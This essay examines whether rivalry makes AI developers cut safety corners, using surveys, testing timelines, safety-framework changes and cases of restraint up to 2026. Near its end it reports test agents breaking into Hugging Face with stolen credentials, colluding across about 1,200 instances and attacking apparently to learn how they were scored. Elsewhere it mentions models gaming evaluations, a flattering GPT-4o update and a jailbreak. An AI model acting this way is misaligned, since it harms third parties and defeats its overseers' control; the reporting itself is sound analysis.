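If most AI researchers thought the technology was safe and wanted it sooner, rivalry would explain little about why they build it. The most useful survey on this question is from late 2023, when Katja Grace and her colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods.

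In one of several versions of a question about extinction, the researchers asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

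Grace and her colleagues also asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents in 2023 didn't want AI to slow down, so competition isn't needed to explain why they kept working. The others may have continued for many reasons, including that one researcher stopping barely affects the pace of the field.

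The people who answer such surveys may not be typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that changes in wording can change the answers substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example of selection, in which people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers was larger than Grace's but had a response rate of only 4%.

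These surveys also cover the whole field, most of which doesn't work for frontier developers, and Grace's came before the incidents of 2026. In a newer but smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Anthropic plans to automate AI research. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it pursues this. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to avoid lawsuits, but Anthropic does give competition as a reason for this work.

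### Money and careers

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Going public makes it easier for staff to sell their shares, as Fortune (2026) noted when the company first filed to do so. Such sums could keep people building AI even if they had no competitors.

The founders' motives are hard to infer from their wealth. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each held a stake worth more than $21 billion at the end of the first week of trading. Each had pledged 80% of their founding shares to charity, which would mean giving away about $17 billion and keeping about $4 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a weaker explanation, but they would still have a reason to want the shares to rise.

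Some of researchers' pay is itself due to rivalry. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. If there were only one frontier developer, researchers would have no rival to move to and would probably earn less.

A sole developer might also have less reason to hurry. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention replaces something the monopolist already sells. If a company earns 60 a year from its current model and could earn 100 from a better one, the better model adds 40 a year for that company but 100 for a newcomer with no product. The monopolist would still want to build it, but could wait longer and test it more thoroughly.

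Financial commitments can make it hard for AI companies to slow down, even without rivals. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those contracts. Competition may have led Anthropic to sign them, but it would still need the revenue to pay for them if every rival disappeared.

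The pressure on Anthropic doesn't amount to compulsion. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a delay of some months. The law doesn't require it to put profit first, either. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must, as a public benefit corporation, balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

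Money can also keep worried staff quiet. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his wealth. OpenAI then dropped the policy, and he kept his shares.

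### The people who left

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of qualifying for any of its shares. But he kept his OpenAI shares, and in November he called them "blood money" while explaining that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

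International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, few people at either company fit the usual picture of someone who sees the danger, wants to stop and gives in to competition, and many at Anthropic took their concern as a reason to build.

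He also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he feared it would skip steps in its oversight as the pressure grew. His complaint that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore mainly about what they were trying to build.

About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. He said many safety researchers he knew felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton had worked where he could see such pressure, but his statement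 doesn't name a test or safeguard that Anthropic dropped because of a rival.

The earlier departure of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026, is more ambiguous. He wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he doesn't say where the pressure came from in the passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. The Decoder blames commercial growth and the need to raise billions. Both would exist without rivals, though probably on a smaller scale.

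The work continued after all these departures. Four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace. Business Standard describes the resignation as the latest trigger for the debate over pace. Anthropic released another model later that month. According to Zarkesh, it has since delayed a pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The resignations may have contributed to these changes, as may the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems.

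Some earlier resignations added to the competition. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and the company they started, Anthropic, became its chief rival. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks. He complained that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to products.

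Anthropic reported that it lost only 1% of its staff in the year to September through departures it regretted. It employed about 5,300 people by then, so that is roughly 50 people at most. Staff may stay because they believe in the company, because their shares are rising in value or because they think a rival would be worse, and we can't tell which from the figure.

### Objecting from the inside

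Most people with ethical concerns about their work stay in their jobs. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. The participants' concerns ranged from bugs to whether their industry should exist. Their organisations' incentives and fear for their own jobs often prevented them from resolving those concerns, even when they were fairly senior.

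Some of these people worked for non-profit organisations or for firms outside the technology industry. A boss can overrule an ethical objection without being in a race, so an overruled objection at an AI company isn't enough to show that competition was responsible.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when teams were preparing to launch a product. They couldn't easily express ethical gains in the numbers managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Competition may explain some of the rush to launch, but it doesn't obviously explain the reorganisations or the use of numerical goals.

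Both studies predate the events of 2026 and concern ordinary software more than frontier AI. The closest recent evidence is the article by Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late November. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

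Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, which could happen even at a company with no competitors. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

This wasn't a signed statement, and the article doesn't specify how many people held each view. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article doesn't name the employees. Anonymity makes their claims harder to check, but they have good reason to ask for it, since they could lose their jobs and lower the value of their own shares.

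### Telling the motives apart

Heavy spending, long hours and frequent releases are consistent with all of these motives. The observations in the table are more useful for distinguishing them because they cover cases where the motives lead to different behaviour.

| | If fear of rivals is the main cause | If curiosity, money or belief in the benefits is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival releases a stronger model** | The developer cuts its testing or brings training forward | Its plans stay much the same |
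| **The nearest rival falls far behind** | It takes more time over safety | It carries on as before |
| **Rivals offer a slowdown that everyone can check** | It accepts if it fears the risk | It refuses or asks for exceptions |

Two companies may speed up at the same time because both have received better chips or learned of the same new method, rather than because they are competing. The best evidence would be a testing schedule that a company wrote before a rival's launch, which researchers could compare with what the company then did. They could also compare products within one company, as Hill and Stein compared scientists, to see whether it does less testing on products that have a close competitor.

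The Manhattan Project continued after the defeat of Nazi Germany, the rival that had prompted it. No frontier AI developer has yet been without serious rivals, so there is no comparable evidence of what one would do.

The most direct test would be to offer developers a joint slowdown with verifiable compliance, but their answers would need careful interpretation. A developer that trails its rivals might refuse because the terms would lock in their lead, even if it fears the risk as much as they do. The leader might accept to protect its position.

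## What have AI companies done when safety work slowed them down?

AI companies have at times shortened safety tests, published safety reports late and withdrawn promises. Outsiders rarely see the testing schedules that would best show whether competition was the reason, so they have had to rely on weaker evidence.

The most direct evidence is a document or statement in which the company gives competition as a reason. Accounts from staff are less direct, because most are anonymous and the staff may not know why executives made their decisions. Timing alone proves little, since companies release models so often that some launches will fall close together by chance.

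| | What ties it to a rival | What happened to safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Google's chatbot, 2023** | Internal presentation | Google planned faster reviews |
| **Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023** | Internal email and the chief executive's remarks | Faults reached the public, but Microsoft may not have cut any tests |
| **OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024** | Anonymous sources and timing | OpenAI squeezed testing into about a week |
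| **OpenAI's testing, 2025** | Anonymous sources | Some testers got days instead of months |
| **Late safety reports, 2025** | Timing alone | Outsiders could not check the tests at release |
| **OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 2025** | Leaked memo and anonymous sources | No good evidence of less safety testing |
| **OpenAI's safety framework, 2025** | Published policy | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky system |
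| **Google's weapons pledge, 2025** | Executives' public statement | Google dropped the pledge |
| **Anthropic's safety framework, 2026** | Published policy | Anthropic dropped a promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards |

### The rush to release chatbots

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It demonstrated the underlying model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not turn it into a public product. Its caution was partly commercial. In December 2022, executives told staff that Google had to move more carefully than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation, CNBC reported.

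OpenAI had hurried too. According to The New York Times, its executives had staff prepare ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first.

Google then declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten its search business (Fortune, 2025). In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" for quicker ethical reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled her reviewers, who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

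This case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Google had much the same technology and staff in January 2023 as in November 2022, and its own presentation described the change of policy. But Google also learned from ChatGPT's success that people would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes, and it might have relaxed its standards for that reason even if OpenAI had posed no threat to its business.

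Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. The New York Times later quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to release a product would win in the long run.

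Within days, the chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that long ones could confuse the model. The email shows why one executive wanted to hurry, but not that Microsoft skipped a test that would have caught the fault.

OpenAI was more patient with GPT-4, the model behind the Bing chatbot, and spent about six months testing and improving it before its full release in March 2023. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI described racing between developers as a danger in its own right. It had asked forecasters how the release might speed up its rivals. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

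### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced a major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had felt pressure to finish its tests in about a week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

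The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google's conference. If so, competition set a launch date that the safety tests then had to meet. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat an announcement by Google. This is only one side's claim, but it matches what the anonymous sources told the newspaper.

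According to the Journal, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for a model's ability to persuade people. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. More time might therefore have produced a more accurate assessment without changing the decision to release.

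### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but gave some testers of newer models less than a week. One current tester called this reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious.

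Many other outlets carried the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but all relied on the same interviews. The Financial Times' sources blamed competitive pressure. They were close enough to the work to know how long the tests took, but they probably didn't know how executives had weighed the reasons for hurrying.

The AI evaluator METR partly supports their account. It tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month and wrote that it did the testing in a relatively short time.

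The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI used those six months to improve the model as well as to look for dangers, and GPT-4 was a bigger advance on its predecessor than most later releases have been. A small update to a model that testers already know may not need six months of testing. But o3 was one of OpenAI's most capable models, and a few days is a short time to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

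### Safety reports that came late

Companies usually describe a model's safety tests in a report called a system card or model card. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

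Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

The evidence linking these delays to competition is weak. The companies were releasing models in quick succession, but nobody has produced a document or witness showing that a rival's launch delayed a report. Writing up results may simply have been a low priority. A company that published late may still have run the tests, but outsiders could not check them during the weeks when many people were first using the model. That makes it harder for customers to reward careful companies.

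### OpenAI's "code red"

In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Google released Gemini 3. On 1 December, Altman declared his own "code red" at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he wrote a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and telling staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the code red as a response to Gemini 3.

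OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Verge had reported, in an article that TechYes reproduced, that the company moved the release forward from later in the month because of its competitors. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, denied that the emergency was the reason for that week's release, though she said it had helped. She also said OpenAI had been working on the model for many months, Fortune (2025) reported. This doesn't contradict The Verge's report, because a company can spend months on a model and still bring its launch forward by a week or two.

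Some staff asked for more time, according to The Wall Street Journal, and executives went ahead anyway. But the staff reportedly wanted to improve the model, which isn't the same as wanting to test its safety. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2*, a less reliable source, mentions a concern closer to safety. It reports that some staff worried about relying more on users' feedback, because training too heavily on it had made earlier versions of ChatGPT excessively agreeable.

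The memo is strong evidence that a rival's success can change a frontier developer's plans within weeks, but it gives little reason to think that safety suffered. None of the work Altman is known to have delayed was safety testing, and postponing autonomous agents may even have reduced risk for a while.

### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its non-profit origins. The case made many of the founders' early emails public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they had no chance of staying relevant next to Google and its AI company, DeepMind, without a dramatic change in resources and execution.

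These emails are better evidence of motive than later interviews, because the writers were not defending themselves to the public. Musk now runs a competitor and has an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but the emails show his own competitive reasoning as well as Altman's. They help explain why the founders started OpenAI and sought so much money for it, but they don't show that OpenAI later skipped a safety test because of Google.

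One known dispute over a safety review at OpenAI has no clear link to a rival, and impatience could explain it as well as competition could. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need approval from the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When Murati checked, OpenAI's top lawyer said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

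### OpenAI's clause about competitors

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This spread is some of the best evidence for a race to the top, although government pressure also helped. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since stated in their frameworks how competitors' behaviour could change their own standards.

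OpenAI revised its framework four days after the Financial Times report. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

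The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a cyberattack, OpenAI would prevent few attacks by refusing to give them, and it might lose customers who need similar information for defence.

The clause drew criticism, and Fortune (2025) quoted a statement about it from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The conditions prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a careless rival's, but would let it make them almost as weak. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because each company that relaxes its safeguards can argue that it adds little to the danger others have already created, even if several companies together add a lot.

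In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded the company's standard for that risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and did not cite competition as a reason.

The clause allows OpenAI to make an adjustment but doesn't require one. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so if it keeps that promise, the public should be able to tell whether it has used the clause.

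### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic wrote in its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that its safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

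Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

An appendix lists the promises Anthropic still makes, which vary with what its competitors do. The strictest ones apply to "highly capable" models, defined for now as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

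| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one** | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
| **Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong safety measures** | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay if it cannot |
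| **A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying if it has no close competitor, and to matching competitors that are careful. It doesn't promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. This omission is the most direct evidence any frontier developer has published for the weak claim. Matching careful competitors is the strategy of a player in an assurance game, who will be careful if the others are.

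Even so, several facts limit what the change proves. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for future competition rather than giving in to a particular decision by a rival. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that the old pledge was never unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival, and the 2024 version broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even before the change, Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would pause.

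Competition was also only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement. Another was that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological capability, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also cited slow government action and the fact that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. RAND, for example, had judged it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable states.

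A company without rivals would face the same difficulties with testing and security, but it could wait for better methods without falling behind. It would still lose revenue by waiting, so Anthropic would have had some reason to drop the pledge even without competitors.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the new policy at first but decided they would rather the company be open about what it would do than make a promise it would probably not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical and treats the rewrite as a question of whether Anthropic can be trusted, since it had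 gone back on earlier commitments.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This gives outsiders less assurance than a duty to pause would, because nobody can hold the company to it. But Anthropic also accepted a new duty that may help settle arguments about its motives. If it judges the risk from AI systems like its own to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a public report, though it may redact some details. If the danger from rivals' systems is a major reason for going ahead, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

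### Google's pledge on weapons

Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after thousands of its staff protested against its work on a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, it removed both pledges from its principles.

James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead in AI. They also said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

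Google gave rivalry between countries as a reason, but it also had commercial rivals for defence work. Over the previous year or so, OpenAI had relaxed its ban on military uses, and Anthropic had agreed to provide its models to American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. Nobody has shown which kind of competition mattered more. Google may also have wanted the contracts for their own sake, or changed its mind about whether the work was wrong. Unlike shortening a safety test, working for the military can follow from a moral belief, such as the belief that democracies need strong defences.

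### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies from A to F. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. They used public documents and some companies' answers to a questionnaire.

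| | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C |
| **xAI** | D |
| **Z.ai** | D |
| **Meta** | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− |

No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave similarly low scores in July 2025 when it rated how well five companies managed risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and xAI lowest, at 18%.

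The grades depend partly on judgement. The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral organiser, since it has called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but outside experts do the grading. A company can score better than an equally careful one by publishing more. The experts finished grading before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before the security incidents of 2026, so the grades may no longer describe current practice.

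The differences between companies' scores are better evidence about the effect of competition than the low average, which could come from rivalry, indifference or the difficulty of the problem. Meta competes in much the same market as Anthropic but scored far lower. If competition alone determined safety practice, companies under similar pressure should behave more alike.

### Faster tests and lessons from real use

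OpenAI has responded to complaints about short tests by saying that testing has become more efficient. In its 2025 framework update, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

This is a reasonable answer for dangers that the company already knows about. A computer can put thousands of questions about chemical weapons to a model overnight and compare its answers with those of the previous version. The answer is less convincing for unfamiliar dangers. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers had found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A few days of testing would have missed them unless someone had already written an automated test for them.

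Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Companies may therefore need to spend some of the time they save through automation checking whether test results are reliable.

The Financial Times also reported that some testers worked on earlier versions of a model rather than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, and they don't know how much of the time saved came from better methods and how much from less testing. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing which tests it ran on each model, how long they took and which planned tests it dropped.

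Developers also argue that releasing a system teaches them things no laboratory test would. Microsoft, for example, said it had not fully expected people to hold such long conversations with Bing. In a stronger example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

But OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Real use then confirmed the testers' concern, which the company's measurements had missed. OpenAI did not say that it went ahead because of a competitor.

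Learning from real use works best when the harm is small and the company can reverse its decision. Microsoft could shorten conversations and OpenAI could restore the previous version, but neither company could undo the harm if a model had helped somebody make a biological weapon. The argument for learning from real use also fails when models cause damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

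After that breach, OpenAI began to rewrite its framework again, this time to strengthen it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI accepted this overhead while its rivals were as close as ever, though it said the tighter rules were not solely a response to the breach (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI was also citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause to argue for common standards that would let developers be careful without losing ground to one another.

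## When have AI companies held back at a cost to themselves?

AI companies have sometimes withheld a model, paused training or refused work, and most of the known cases date from 2026. These cases are the best evidence against the strong claim, but only if the companies gave something up. Four tests help sort them: whether the company lost anything by holding back, whether it acted without waiting for its rivals, whether it acted before anyone was harmed, and whether outsiders can verify what it did.

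Even when a case passes all four tests, a rival can undo the effect by supplying what the first company withheld.

### Early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the team that built it, as Tech Trenches points out. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. Two recent graduates released their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so waiting cost it little.

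Anthropic probably gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November and won most of the customers and publicity. When Anthropic released Claude in 2023, only users it had approved could try the first version, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The public got access in July with Claude 2.

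Anthropic's decision may have delayed the rush to release chatbots by several months, but it could not prevent the rush once OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is also hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up, because it was little known and might not have matched ChatGPT's success even if it had launched first.

A smaller case shows the competitive pressure more clearly. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it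 slightly late.

Anthropic moved its launch date by a week, a delay Amodei called painful. The delay was short, but OpenAI had reportedly allowed about the same time for all of GPT-4o's safety tests the year before, fitting the tests to the launch date rather than moving it.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It said the model was too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post about the company's finances, reports that Mozilla released a single version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws found in its first tests of the model, and that the internet company Cloudflare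 tried the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back since February. He estimated that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

This case counts against the strong claim more than any other at a frontier developer. Anthropic still built Mythos, but most people got access to it later, and some of the flaws it could have exploited had been fixed by then. An attacker who obtained a similar model in June would have found Firefox harder to break into than in February.

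The protection had gaps. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A head start for defenders also lasts only until another company releases a model with similar capabilities, and it doesn't help people who don't update their software.

The cost is Amodei's own estimate, and Anthropic may have had reasons besides ethical concern to delay Mythos. It could have faced lawsuits and a political backlash if criminals had used Mythos in a major attack. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei lists as sacrifices, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost. But he thinks other considerations, some of them not public, forced Anthropic to make several of those choices.

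Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable that June doesn't count as restraint, because the Trump administration ordered it after someone found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. *AI #173*, a newsletter written a week into the suspension, argued that no such fix was possible, because a model skilled enough to write secure code also knows how to find insecure code. Anthropic released an updated version on 1 September. The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if left to choose.

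### The agents that broke out of their tests

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill began to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July.

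METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test was scoring them.

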